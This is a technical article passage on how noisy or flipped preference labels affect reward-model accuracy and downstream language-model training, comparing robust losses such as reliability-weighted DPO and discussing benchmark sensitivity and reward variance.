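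| Reward model and task | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Flipping 20% of the labels in the same dialogue data lowered one reward model's score by 1.7 points and another's by 7.9. A developer therefore can't predict how much a reward model will gain from better labels without testing that model.

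#### Damage that accuracy doesn't reveal

Researchers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, but accuracy can miss damage from wrong labels. In another part of the study on choice blindness, Wu trained reward models after swapping some of the labels. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the reward model's preference reversed on 11% of pairs. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved at about 16% wrong labels for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

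Public benchmarks are not very sensitive to label quality. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of the training labels with random ones, the RewardBench score fell only from 0.843 to 0.757. Switching between two reasonable aggregation methods alters the labels far less, so it would barely change the score.

Random errors may also be the wrong comparison. Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact. Aggregation methods disagree mostly about close calls, so their errors could matter more than an overall error rate suggests. But an aggregator is unlikely to do as much damage as Wu's test, which reversed every close call and so taught the model a consistent wrong pattern. If an aggregator's errors go in both directions, a reward model can average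 many of them out.

#### A better loss can matter more than better labels

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the clearest evidence against the assumption. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 preference pairs, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that gives less weight to labels the model strongly contradicts. A reward model compared each result with a model trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good.

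| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

With 30% of labels flipped, two models trained on identical labels differed by about 20 points. The weighted version also beat the model trained on unflipped labels. Its win rate rose slightly as the labels got worse, but this is probably due to chance, since the last result varied by about three points between runs.

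The reward models in *Unbiased Alignment* show something similar. Its loss for one label is

−log((e^d + a) / (e^d + 1))

where d is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, and a depends on the share of labels the developer assumes to be wrong. At a = 0 this is the ordinary loss. A larger a limits the penalty when the model strongly disagrees with a label. On summaries, Llama-3.2-3B reached 83.2% with this loss and 20% of the labels flipped, compared with 79.4% for the ordinary loss and no added flips.

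Changing the loss requires no extra ratings, so a developer who believes that each item has a correct answer should try it before paying for a reference panel. It is a poor substitute for the panel when the goal is to estimate the share of people who prefer each response. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and the developer sets a for an error rate of 40%. The loss then pushes the predicted probability of A towards 1, because it treats the 30% who prefer B as mistaken.

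#### From the reward model to the language model

A better reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. It also used 17 reward models for full training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. There the benefit of a higher score levelled off, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. But results dropped significantly when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. In full training, these other influences could easily hide a small gain in label quality.

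Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank responses with perfect accuracy and still make training slow, if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the language model is likely to write. The minimum training time scales with the variance of those scores to the power of −1/3, so it rises as the variance falls.

Suppose one reward model scores four responses 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 0, 2.8, 2.9 and 3. Both rank the responses correctly and use the same range. If the language model almost never writes the response scored 0 and writes the others equally often, the first reward model's scores have 100 times the variance of the second's. The minimum training time is then about 4.6 times as long with the second reward model. Two aggregation methods with the same average error could differ in this way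 if one of them shrinks the differences between the scores of good responses.

The last step of the pilot should therefore use more than one measure. The developer can train each reward model several times with different random seeds, using the loss planned for the full project, and compare the models' log loss on the test panel's votes. Each reward model can then choose among responses from the language model the developer intends to train, and members of the test panel can compare the choices without knowing which method produced them. Full training runs can show whether an advantage survives, but they are worth paying for only if one method wins these comparisons.
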